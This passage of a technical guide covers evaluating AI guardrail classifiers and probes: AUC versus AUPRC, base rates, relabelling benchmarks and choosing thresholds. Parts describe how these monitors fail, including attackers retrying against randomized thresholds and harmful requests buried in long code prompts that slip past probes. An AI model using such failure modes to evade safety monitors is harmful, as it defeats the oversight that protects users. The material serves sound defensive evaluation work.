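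The first term counts the pairs that the guardrail ranks in the order implied by the benchmark's labels, and the second gives half credit for pairs in which both inputs belong to the same class under the policy. With a = 0.31 and b = 0.03, the AUC is 0.83. In practice, disputed inputs tend to be borderline, so they would probably score higher than plainly benign ones and the AUC would fall less. Still, a guardrail that makes no mistakes by its own policy could easily score ten points below a perfect AUC.

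### Supplying the policy or relabelling

The easiest remedy is to put the benchmark's policy in the guardrail's prompt. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.837 with its own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, above the API's 0.856. The examples may also have helped by showing Llama Guard what the benchmark's text looks like. This works only for guardrails that accept instructions. As *Bielik Guard* (2026), a report on Polish-language classifiers, points out, a classifier with fixed outputs can't be given a new policy this way, and neither can a probe.

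Developers can instead relabel the benchmark. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google's report on an image guardrail, describes relabelling part of UnsafeBench, a public image benchmark, under Google's policies. Google also tested a rival guardrail, LlavaGuard, with both its original policy and Google's. On images labelled under the "dangerous content" policy, LlavaGuard's FPR was 72.7% with its own policy and 31.4% with Google's, so the difference in policy wording accounted for more than half of its apparent false alarms.

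The relabelled set had 603 images, and two of its three categories had so few unsafe images that Google used the false positive rate instead of F1 as the main measure for those two. A tester who plans to relabel should therefore start with more unsafe examples than the final test needs.

The tester's choice of which items to relabel also matters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware, describes a review of its guardrail's failures that concluded most of the apparent misses were benign prompts mislabelled as unsafe. That may be right, but reviewing only failures leaves labelling errors that favour the guardrail uncorrected. Suppose a guardrail flags 900 of 1,000 prompts labelled unsafe and 40 of 1,000 labelled benign. If 70 of the 100 misses and 45 of the 900 catches are really benign, a review of failures alone can correct the 70 labels but not the 45.

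| Labels corrected | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 4.0% |
| Misses only | 96.8% | 3.7% |
| Misses and catches | 96.6% | 7.6% |

Reviewing only the misses slightly lowers the measured FPR, but reviewing both the misses and the catches nearly doubles it. The reviewers should therefore get a random sample and not see the guardrail's output. With 200 items, they can estimate a disagreement rate of 16% to within about five percentage points.

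A relabelled benchmark is also no longer fully external, because the developer has applied its own policy to it. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that adapts to new policies. It documents an audit of changed labels and notes that a change doesn't mean the original label was wrong. Publishing results under both sets of labels lets readers see how much the results depend on the relabelling.

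*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabels samples from nine datasets under one set of categories because matching category names directly proved unreliable. Three language models label the samples, and human experts settle disagreements. In *Bielik Guard*, human raters judged every text that any model flagged, using that model's own definition of unsafe. This gives a fair measure of each model's precision but leaves recall unknown, because the texts that no model flagged have no labels.

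Ovalle and colleagues report results for each benchmark with the original labels, after filtering, and after filtering with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items. On requests, Mistral's Shieldstral leads Iris on the original labels, with a mean F1 of 0.819 against 0.816. After filtering, Iris leads by 0.941 to 0.874. However, the two judging models are also among the models being compared, and the filter removes exactly the items that both got wrong by the original labels. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, rose from 0.779 to 0.942. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say it is why they publish the unfiltered results.

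### Base rate and AUPRC

AUPRCs from two datasets aren't comparable unless the datasets have similar base rates, even if both follow the same policy. A classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2% has a precision of 97% when 48% of inputs are unsafe, as in Meta's dataset. Its precision falls to 75% when 7% are unsafe, roughly the share in ToxicChat, and to 29% when 1% are unsafe.

A simple model can estimate how much of the difference between Llama Guard's AUPRCs comes from base rates. The model assumes that unsafe and benign scores follow bell curves with the same spread, set far enough apart to match each classifier's AUPRC on its home dataset. Changing only the base rate then gives the expected AUPRCs below.

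| Dataset | Share unsafe | Llama Guard, expected | Llama Guard, measured | OpenAI's API, expected | OpenAI's API, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set | 48% | (home) | 0.945 | 0.92 | 0.764 |
| OpenAI's test set | 31% | 0.90 | 0.847 | (home) | 0.856 |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 0.71 | 0.626 | 0.60 | 0.588 |

The base rate alone would explain about three quarters of Llama Guard's drop in AUPRC on ToxicChat and nearly all of the API's. The API falls short most clearly on Meta's test set, where its AUPRC is 0.16 below the expected value. This fits the explanation that the API lacked the categories for most of Meta's unsafe prompts. The expected values are rough because real scores don't follow exact bell curves, but they show that the lowest AUPRC in a table row doesn't necessarily reflect the worst ranking.

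A high base rate can also make an outside dataset look easy. Ghosh and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.895 for the API on Nvidia's data, higher than the API's 0.856 on OpenAI's own data. But more than half of Nvidia's test set is unsafe, so random guessing would score above 0.5.

A tester can compare AUPRCs across datasets by recomputing them at a common base rate. This needs no new data, because precision can be calculated for any base rate from the TPR and FPR at each point on the ROC curve. Using the operator's own base rate also gives the precision the operator should expect, provided the TPR and FPR are the same on the operator's data.

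F1 also depends on the base rate. On the filtered OpenAI set, 26% of items are unsafe and Shieldstral's F1 is 0.733. When Ovalle and colleagues repeated unsafe items until the classes were equal, F1 rose to 0.886. Together, the two F1 values imply a TPR of about 99% and an FPR of about 25%, so the balanced F1 looks respectable even though the guardrail flags about a quarter of safe requests.

### Is AUPRC better when unsafe inputs are rare?

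Davis and Goadrich wrote that precision-recall curves are more informative than ROC curves on highly skewed data. Saito and Rehmsmeier similarly argued that ROC plots can be misleading on such data because readers misinterpret specificity, which is 1 minus the FPR. An FPR of 2% looks small on a plot even when most flags are wrong.

McDermott and colleagues reject a stronger claim that many people have drawn from such work, that AUPRC is better for comparing models whenever positives are rare. They found 424 papers that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite no source and 135 cite only sources that don't make it. The most common wrong citation is Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve but not the area under it.

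Their argument rests on a formula for AUPRC like the one that gives AUC as 1 minus the average FPR:

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{share flagged}}\right]$$

As before, the average is taken over thresholds set at each unsafe input's score. The base rate π is the same for every classifier on a given dataset, so it doesn't affect how they compare. The important difference from the AUC formula is the division by the share of inputs flagged, which gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking.

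For example, among the ten messages scored earlier, swapping the Python question with the password script just below it raises the AUC from 0.833 to 0.875. Swapping the crime novel with the bedtime story just below it raises the AUC by the same amount. But the first swap raises the AUPRC from 0.83 to 0.89, while the second raises it only to 0.85.

AUPRC is therefore appropriate when false alarms are very harmful, whether or not positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when misses do more harm than false alarms or when nobody knows how the classifier will be used. By that advice, AUPRC is a better fit for a guardrail that blocks messages automatically than for one that sends possible bioweapons requests to human reviewers.

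They also prove that, under certain conditions, AUPRC favours improvements in groups with higher base rates. In a simulation with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group, and in one version it lowered the 1% group's AUC. Results on real data were mixed when the groups' base rates were similar. For a guardrail, the groups might be languages, so a developer who selects models by AUPRC could neglect a language in which attacks are rare.

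Davis and Goadrich proved that if one classifier's ROC curve is higher than another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is higher too. The choice between the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve therefore matters only when the two classifiers' curves cross.

### Easy and hard benign inputs

AUC doesn't depend on how many benign inputs there are, but it does depend on what kind they are. If a share w₁ of the benign inputs is of one kind, w₂ of another, and so on, then

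$$\text{AUC} = w_1\,\text{AUC}_1 + w_2\,\text{AUC}_2 + \dots$$

where each AUC on the right compares all the unsafe inputs with one kind of benign input. Suppose a guardrail has an AUC of 0.99 against small talk and 0.80 against harmless questions about weapons and hacking. Its overall AUC is 0.97 if 90% of the benign inputs are small talk, and 0.82 if 10% are. A developer can therefore raise the AUC just by adding recipes and birthday greetings to the test set.

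Hard benign inputs can change which guardrail looks best. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guardrails, including their own, on six benchmarks. WildGuard had a higher average AUPRC than Llama Guard 3, 0.927 against 0.873. But on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito", WildGuard flagged 23% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 5%. The smallest Granite Guardian flagged 72%. Each percentage comes from a single threshold per guardrail, so a guardrail can also have a low percentage because it flags few prompts of any kind, including harmful ones.

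Some benchmark makers now deliberately write hard benign inputs. Kang and colleagues had a language model rewrite unsafe examples so that they kept the topic but complied with the rule. Ovalle and colleagues sorted their test requests into clearly harmless, borderline but harmless, borderline but harmful, and clearly harmful. None of the eight guardrails they tested on these requests reached an F1 of 90%.

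A test made only of hard cases would understate performance on ordinary traffic, just as one made only of small talk would overstate it. It is best to measure the AUC against each kind of benign input separately. An operator can then label a sample of its own traffic to estimate how common each kind is, and average the AUCs with those shares as weights.

### Pooled and per-dataset AUC

Testers often combine several datasets and compute one AUC, which can make a useless classifier look good. Suppose two datasets are the same size, and 90% of the inputs in A are unsafe but only 10% in B. Within each dataset, a classifier's scores are unrelated to whether an input is unsafe. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 2 in A and 0 in B. The classifier's AUC is 0.5 within each dataset but about 0.84 when the two are combined.

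After pooling, most unsafe inputs come from A and most benign ones from B:

| Unsafe input from | Benign input from | Share of pairs | Chance that the unsafe input scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 81% | 0.921 |
| A | A | 9% | 0.5 |
| B | B | 9% | 0.5 |
| B | A | 1% | 0.079 |

The weighted average is 0.84. The classifier has learned only to tell the datasets apart, which is the extreme case of a dataset shortcut.

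Pooling datasets can also make a good classifier look worse. Suppose the AUC is 0.95 within each of two equal-sized datasets, and half the inputs in each are unsafe. If every score in one dataset is two standard deviations higher, perhaps because its texts are longer, the pooled AUC is 0.87. The lower figure matters to an operator who must use one threshold for both kinds of text, but it doesn't mean the ranking within either dataset is poor.

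The tester should therefore report the AUC for each dataset, and average them if a single number is needed. A dataset with only one class has no AUC, so the tester can report its TPR or FPR at a fixed threshold instead.

### Tracing a gap between in-house and external results

A developer whose guardrail scores 0.95 in-house and 0.80 on a benchmark can narrow down the cause of the gap with a few checks, starting with the easiest.

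1. Confirm that both figures are the same measure, computed from the same kind of score. If they are AUPRCs or F1s, recompute them at a common base rate. If the gap closes, nothing is wrong with the ranking.
2. Break pooled figures down by dataset. If a high in-house AUC falls towards 0.5 within each dataset, the pooling produced it.
3. Compare the two labelling policies category by category. Measure the TPR separately for harms that the guardrail's policy doesn't cover, and if the guardrail reads instructions, run it again with the benchmark's policy.
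4. Have people relabel a random sample under the guardrail's policy, including items that it got right. Compute the AUC on the sample with both sets of labels.
5. Compute the AUC against each kind of benign input, and compare like with like. An in-house set full of small talk will usually show a smaller gap on the benchmark's easy inputs.

A uniform shift in the scores can't explain a gap in AUC computed on a single dataset, because it doesn't change how the examples are ranked. If a gap remains after these checks, the likely causes are unfamiliar kinds of attack, or shortcuts or leaked test data that inflated the in-house AUC.

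## Choosing the threshold

An ROC curve shows which operating points a guardrail can reach, but not which one to use. The best choice depends on what happens to a flagged message, how rare attacks are, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### What a flag triggers

Many guardrails block whatever they flag, so a false alarm means refusing someone who did nothing wrong. Jacob and colleagues distinguish an application developer who screens one product's queries from a model provider who screens everything. The provider's detector also screens ordinary chat, which is nearly all benign, so even a low FPR produces many wrongful refusals.

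If a flag sends the message to a human reviewer instead, a false alarm takes a little of the reviewer's time. At two minutes per flag, 1,000 flags a day would occupy about four full-time reviewers, and 10,000 flags about 42. Catching an attack may also prevent less harm, because the model may have answered it before the reviewer sees it. A miss should therefore be weighted by the harm that catching the attack would have prevented, not by all the harm the attack does.

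A flag can also send the message to a second, more accurate classifier. A false alarm then only uses some extra computation, so the first classifier can use a much lower threshold. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) makes a similar distinction in medicine. A screening test that only sends people to a doctor should miss few cases, while a test that leads to an invasive procedure should raise few false alarms.

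### The cost rule

An operator who can put rough numbers on both errors should choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost per input in the same form as Hand's loss formula, but with a separate cost for each error:

$$\pi\,(1-\text{TPR})\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

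Suppose the operator lowers the threshold slightly, which raises the TPR by ΔTPR and the FPR by ΔFPR. The extra catches save π · C_miss · ΔTPR per message, and the extra false alarms cost (1 − π) · C_false alarm · ΔFPR. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger. At the best threshold the two are equal, so

$$\frac{\Delta\text{TPR}}{\Delta\text{FPR}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

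The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. A typical curve is steep at the bottom left and flattens towards the right, so the operator should move right along it until the slope falls to this value.

If one message in 10,000 is unsafe and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the ROC curve's slope at the best threshold is 9,999/1,000, or about 10. The operator should keep lowering the threshold while each extra percentage point of FPR adds at least ten percentage points of TPR.

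Some thresholds are never the best choice, however heavily missed unsafe messages and false alarms are weighted. Provost and Fawcett show that these are the thresholds whose points lie below a straight line between two other points on the curve. For the ten messages scored earlier, 0.60 is such a threshold, because 0.77 catches the same three unsafe messages with one false alarm instead of two.

### A day with one million messages

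Suppose a provider receives a million messages a day, 100 of them unsafe, and runs the Llama 8B version of PromptShield. The table applies the detector's published rates to this traffic. The last two columns give the total harm from a day's errors, measured in false alarms, under two assumptions about how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

| FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Cost if a miss = 1,000 | Cost if a miss = 100 |
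|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 15,200 | 10,500 |
| 0.5% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% | 17,200 | 6,200 |
| 0.1% | 65 | 1,000 | 6% | 35,700 | 4,500 |
| 0.05% | 48 | 500 | 9% | 53,000 | 5,700 |
| No guardrail | 0 | 0 | undefined | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The detector can still be useful even though more than nine flags in ten are false alarms, even at an FPR of 0.05%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the point with the lowest expected loss is the one with the lowest precision. Going from an FPR of 0.5% to 1% raises TPR by 7 points, a slope of 14, which is still above the break-even slope of 10. The best threshold can't be much lower than the one that gives a 1% FPR, because only 5.2% of attacks remain to be caught. Even if TPR rose straight to 100%, an FPR above about 1.5% would give a higher expected loss than stopping at 1%.

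If a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the required slope is 100 and the best of these points is the one with an FPR of 0.1%. Running the detector at an FPR of 1% would then be slightly worse than having no guardrail. If a miss is less than about 10.5 times as bad, even the 0.05% setting does more harm than good.

Smits suggests that decision-makers don't need an exact cost ratio, only a judgement about which error is more important to avoid. When attacks are rare, that judgement isn't enough to choose a threshold. "A miss is worse" is true whether the cost ratio is 2 or 10,000, but a ratio of 2 gives a slope of about 5,000 and a ratio of 10,000 gives a slope of about 1.

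A range of plausible values is more useful. Provost and Fawcett recommend computing the slope at both ends of the range and checking whether the choice changes. Suppose the base rate is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000, and a miss is as bad as 500 to 2,000 false alarms. The slope is then between 2.5 and 40. Of the four settings in the table, 0.5% is best at a slope of 40 and 1% is best at a slope of 2.5. This operator can therefore rule out the two strictest settings despite being quite unsure about the inputs.

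### Applying the cost rule to a score

The cost rule also works for one message at a time. If p is the probability that a message is unsafe, flagging it is better when p · C_miss is greater than (1 − p) · C_false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, this means flagging every message with p above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

However, a guardrail's score is rarely the right probability for live traffic. About half of PromptShield's training data was attacks, and a classifier trained on such a mix tends to give probabilities that fit that mix. We can convert these to probabilities for live traffic using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common a score is among unsafe inputs as among benign ones. This ratio equals the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. A ratio of 10 means a probability of 0.91 (10/11) if half the inputs are unsafe, but about 0.001 if one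 in 10,000 is. If the best threshold is at this ratio, it is 0.91 on the first scale and 0.001 on the second, but it flags the same messages on both. Reading the threshold off a measured ROC curve avoids having to know which scale the scores are on.

### The default of 0.5, Youden's J and maximum F1

Much software flags an input when its score is above 0.5. Jacob and colleagues object that this treats misses and false alarms as equally important, which is true if the scores are correct probabilities for live traffic. If the scores are instead correct for a training set that is half unsafe, a threshold of 0.5 picks the point where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. When one message in 10,000 is an attack, that treats a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. If the scores are uncalibrated, 0.5 has no particular meaning. Going by its rates on the PromptShield benchmark, the first Prompt Guard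 would catch 23 of the 100 daily attacks at a threshold of 0.5 and raise about 29,000 false alarms.

Youden's J is TPR minus FPR, and medical researchers often choose the threshold that maximizes it. It needs neither costs nor a base rate, which makes it look neutral. Smits shows that it actually implies a cost ratio that changes with the base rate. Since J gives a point of TPR the same weight as a point of FPR, its maximum is where the slope is 1, and the cost rule then gives

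$$\frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

J gives a missed unsafe input and a false alarm equal weight only if half the inputs are unsafe. In Smits's example, a test has the same TPR and FPR at each threshold in two populations, one with 25% of people ill and one with 75%. J therefore picks the same threshold for both. This treats one missed patient as equal to three false alarms in the first population, and three missed patients as equal to one false alarm in the second. Smits accepts J for screening, where a false alarm does little harm, but not as a default.

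A different problem with maximizing F1 is that the threshold depends on the other inputs in the dataset. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if the scores are correct probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, an input with a probability of 0.1 is flagged if it has the highest probability in its batch. If every other input in a large batch has a probability of 0.5, the maximum F1 is about 2/3, the threshold is about 1/3, and the same input is not flagged.

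Lipton and colleagues also prove that if a classifier's scores carry no information, flagging everything maximizes the expected F1. If 1% of inputs are unsafe, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.02, compared with zero for flagging nothing. A developer who tunes a separate threshold for each harm category by F1 may therefore end up flagging all traffic for a category that the guardrail can't recognize. They describe a similar effect in a system that chooses among 26,853 subject labels for medical articles. If the system loses the features that predict rare labels, tuning for the average F1 across labels makes it assign those labels frequently.

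The table below applies these rules, and two from the next subsection, to the "wide" guardrail in the bell-curve example. Traffic is again a million messages a day, 100 of them attacks.

| Rule | Threshold | FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum F1 on a half-unsafe test set | 1.17 | 12.2% | 91 | 122,000 |
| Maximum Youden's J | 1.25 | 10.6% | 89 | 106,000 |
| Minimum cost, a miss = 1,000 false alarms | 2.17 | 1.5% | 63 | 15,000 |
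| Highest TPR with an FPR of at most 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 28 | 1,000 |
| At most 500 flags a day | 3.30 | 0.05% | 21 | 480 |
| Maximum F1 on the actual traffic | 3.78 | 0.008% | 10 | 80 |

Every row uses the same guardrail, with an AUC of 0.961, but the number of false alarms varies by a factor of about 1,500. The two extremes both come from maximizing F1, once on a balanced test set and once on the real mix. A developer who tunes for F1 on a typical benchmark and then deploys that threshold will get the result in the first row.

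### A limit on false alarms or on reviews

Operators often find it easier to say how many false alarms they can tolerate than how bad a miss is. The Neyman-Pearson rule picks the threshold with the highest TPR that keeps the FPR within a stated limit. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* presents it as the approach for when the base rate is unknown. This suits guardrails, since operators rarely know how many attacks they receive.

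A limit on the FPR still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the million-message example, an FPR of 0.1% is the best of the four settings only if a miss is between about 28 and 178 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad, but chooses 0.1% because it sounds strict, lets through about 30 attacks a day that a limit of 1% would catch.

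A hard limit can also make comparisons unstable, because a tiny change in FPR can move a guardrail across the limit. Kramár and colleagues tried a metric with hard FPR cutoffs and found these jumps too confusing, so they instead chose thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

When a classifier's scores come in only a few levels, there may be no threshold that exactly matches the FPR limit. Provost and Fawcett solve this by choosing at random between two thresholds. The four-level guardrail described earlier has an FPR of 0.4% if it flags only level 3 and 3% if it also flags level 2. Flagging every level 3 input and a random 23% of level 2 inputs gives an FPR of 1% and raises the TPR from 45% to 51%. But Kramár and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit the randomness by trying again. An attack at level 2 would get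 through 77% of the time on the first try and 95% of the time within two tries, so most of the gain in TPR would disappear against attackers who keep trying.

If people review the flags, the limit may be a number of messages instead of a rate. Provost and Fawcett treat this as maximizing TPR while keeping the total number of flags, true and false, within what the team can handle. At one million messages a day, a limit of 1,000 flags gives PromptShield an FPR of about 0.09% and a TPR of roughly 63%. If traffic doubles and the team stays the same size, the FPR has to fall to just under 0.05% and the TPR falls below 48%, so the threshold has to rise as traffic grows. If reviews can wait until the end of the day, the team can read the 1,000 highest-scoring messages without setting a threshold.

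### Why the test set can't choose the threshold

Suppose a tester has 1,000 benign inputs and sets the threshold so that it flags exactly ten of them. The measured FPR is then 1.0% by construction. The true FPR could easily be anywhere from 0.55% to 1.8%, and the chance that it exceeds 1% is about 58%. The measured TPR is also unreliable, because the threshold was fitted to chance features of this test set.

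The remedy is to use three sets of data. The developer trains the classifier on the first, chooses the threshold on the second (the validation set), and measures the TPR and FPR on the third without changing the classifier or the threshold. The FPR on the third set will usually differ somewhat from the target, and it is useful to know by how much.

The PromptShield rates in the million-message example have this flaw. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they should have used validation data and recommend that future work do so.

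Following that advice would have required more data than they set aside. Their validation set was about 1,000 random examples from a training set that was half benign, so it had roughly 500 benign inputs. One false alarm among 500 is an FPR of 0.2%, so the set was too small to measure an FPR of 0.1% or 0.05%.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the validation data different from the test data. For ordinary benign prompts, they chose thresholds on non-coding prompts and tested on coding prompts. This is a harder test than drawing both sets from the same source, and probably closer to what happens after deployment.

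### How many benign examples a guarantee needs

A threshold that keeps the FPR within a limit on validation data can still exceed that FPR limit on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples, about half of them benign. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold with a measured FPR of at most 5%. The true FPR exceeded 5% about half the time, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

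Their solution is to set a slightly stricter threshold, using nothing but the ranking of benign scores. The operator scores n benign examples that the guardrail was not trained on, sorts them from lowest to highest, and flags only new inputs that score above the k-th one. The chance that the true FPR exceeds the limit α is then at most

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\,\alpha^{\,n-j}$$

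The operator picks the smallest k that brings this risk below a chosen level δ, such as 5%. The result holds for any classifier and any score distribution, and tied scores only make it more conservative.

The strictest choice is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest benign score. For a limit of 1%, this threshold fails only if all n examples happen to score below the level that the top 1% of benign inputs exceed. Each does so with probability 0.99, so the chance of failure is 0.99ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%, n must be at least

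$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

An operator who wants 95% confidence therefore needs at least 299 benign examples for an FPR limit of 1%. The same calculation gives 2,995 for a limit of 0.1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. With fewer examples, this method can't give the guarantee at any threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) adds that the minimum applies only to the examples set aside to choose the threshold, not to the training data.

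With the bare minimum, the threshold is usually much stricter than necessary. More examples allow some benign scores above it:

| Benign examples | Allowed above the threshold, 1% limit | Allowed above the threshold, 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | no guarantee possible |
| 1,000 | 4 (0.40%) | no guarantee possible |
| 2,995 | 20 (0.67%) | 0 |
| 10,000 | 83 (0.83%) | 4 (0.04%) |

To guarantee that the true FPR is within a limit, the measured FPR has to be below that limit, which can greatly reduce the TPR. With 10,000 benign examples and a limit of 0.1%, the measured FPR can be at most 0.04%. PromptShield catches 65% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1% but less than 48% at 0.04%. With 100,000 examples, the measured FPR could be 0.083%, which would recover most of that loss. Benign messages are usually plentiful, so collecting and checking more of them may be the easiest way to improve a guardrail's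 TPR.

The guarantee assumes that the benign examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the benign traffic, which Tong and colleagues name as a limitation. Three hundred prompts written from ten templates don't count as 300 independent examples. A change in the kind of traffic can also break the guarantee. When Jacob and colleagues trained a detector without chat data and set its threshold for an FPR of 0.05% on application inputs, it flagged 0.32% of chat messages, over six times the target. In *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)*, Qiu, Zhao and Zheng (2026) address the same problem in cancer testing by reweighting the original patients to resemble the new population, using an unlabelled sample from it and its known rate of disease.

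An operator who worries more about misses than false alarms can reverse the method. Flagging every input that scores at or above the lowest score among 59 unsafe examples gives 95% confidence of catching at least 95% of such inputs. Tong and colleagues used this version to limit the share of missed cases when forecasting mass killings, with only 60 killings among 6,365 observations. For guardrails, it is less reliable than the version that limits false alarms, because attackers choose their inputs and can make them unlike the 59 examples.

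### Separate thresholds for each category

A guardrail that returns a score for each kind of harm can have a threshold for each, and the cost rule suggests these should often differ. If one message in a million asks for help with a bioweapon and a miss is as bad as a million false alarms, the slope is 1. If one in a thousand is harassment and a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the slope is 100, so the harassment threshold should be much stricter about false alarms.

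False alarms add up across categories. An operator who wants an overall FPR of at most 1% across ten categories can limit each to 0.1%, which keeps the overall rate within 1% even if no two categories ever flag the same benign message. To be 95% confident that all ten limits hold at once, the operator needs 99.5% confidence in each. This raises the minimum from 2,995 benign examples to 5,296, though the same examples can serve every category. Equal limits are simple, but the operator can catch more attacks within the same overall limit by allowing a higher FPR in the categories where doing so adds the most catches.

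### Cascades

In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens every input and passes doubtful ones to a classifier that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, built to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage only escalates inputs, so it can have far more false alarms than a classifier that refuses them.

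The two stages therefore need different rules. In an early version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system, and this sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second threshold so that this classifier alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The later production version uses a probe as its first stage. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Per million messages, that would be about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. The system used about a fortieth of the computing that a single large classifier would have needed to check everything.

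A cascade of this kind can't catch an attack that its first stage lets through. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the overall TPR is 88%.

In Kramár and colleagues' two-threshold cascade, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the messages whose probe scores fall between the thresholds. The simplest way to set the thresholds is to place them equally far above and below the probe's usual threshold. But wrongly blocking a message and wrongly letting one through do different amounts of harm, so Kramár and colleagues also tried all pairs of thresholds on validation data and kept those with the lowest error for each level of computing cost. The best combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the computing cost, although the error bars were wide and overlapped.

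The ranking guarantee also applies to a cascade that escalates before it refuses. The operator fixes the first threshold, runs a fresh set of benign examples through the cascade, and gives every example that isn't escalated the lowest possible score. The operator then sets the final threshold from the ranking of all the examples. A limit of 0.1% on wrongful refusals therefore requires at least 2,995 benign examples in total, however few reach the second stage.

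## Checking and resetting the threshold on new data

A threshold chosen on validation data can stop working on new data even if the AUC stays the same. An operator therefore has to check the TPR and FPR at the threshold directly, often on unlabelled traffic.

### Why AUC can't reveal a failed threshold

Suppose an update changes every score s to g(s), where g is a strictly increasing function. For any unsafe input u and benign input b,

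$$g(s_u) > g(s_b) \iff s_u > s_b$$

and the new scores tie only if the old ones did. Every pair therefore counts the same as before, and the AUC doesn't change. But an input now reaches the threshold t when g(s) ≥ t, which means s ≥ g⁻¹(t). The update has the same effect as moving the threshold to g⁻¹(t) on the old scores, which is usually a different point on the same ROC curve.

For example, suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and unsafe scores follow one with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 2.33.

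| Change in scores | AUC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| All rise by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| All fall by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Only benign scores rise by 1 | 0.921 | 9.2% | 75% |
| Only unsafe scores fall by 1 | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37% |

On a million benign messages a day, the false positive rate in the second row would produce about 92,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The AUC does fall in the last two rows, but it falls by the same amount in both, even though one guardrail has nine times as many false alarms and the other misses most attacks.

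### Gemini probes on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested how probes perform when the inputs change but the threshold stays fixed. They chose each threshold to minimize a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so in practice they minimized 50 · FPR + 5 · (1 − TPR). By the cost rule, the best threshold is where the ROC curve has a slope of 10. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, these weights make one miss count as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

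The tests also included long prompts. The benign ones combined coding requests with code from public repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attacks were harmful requests with similar code added.

| Probe | FPR, short | FPR, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
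| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The short-prompt columns are almost no help in predicting the long-prompt results. The probes fail in opposite directions because they combine tokens differently. The linear and attention probes average over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request has little effect on the score when 900,000 tokens of code surround it. MultiMax adds up the highest token score from each of its several parts, called heads. Like a maximum over chunks, this total tends to be higher for longer prompts.

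Kramár and colleagues report no AUC for the long prompts, so we can't tell whether the probes ranked them badly or only scored them too high or too low. Both extreme results could occur even with a perfect ranking. For instance, the 20-head probe may have scored every long attack above every long benign prompt, with nearly all of both above the threshold. A separate threshold for long prompts would then fix the problem. If the ranking was poor, only a different probe would help.

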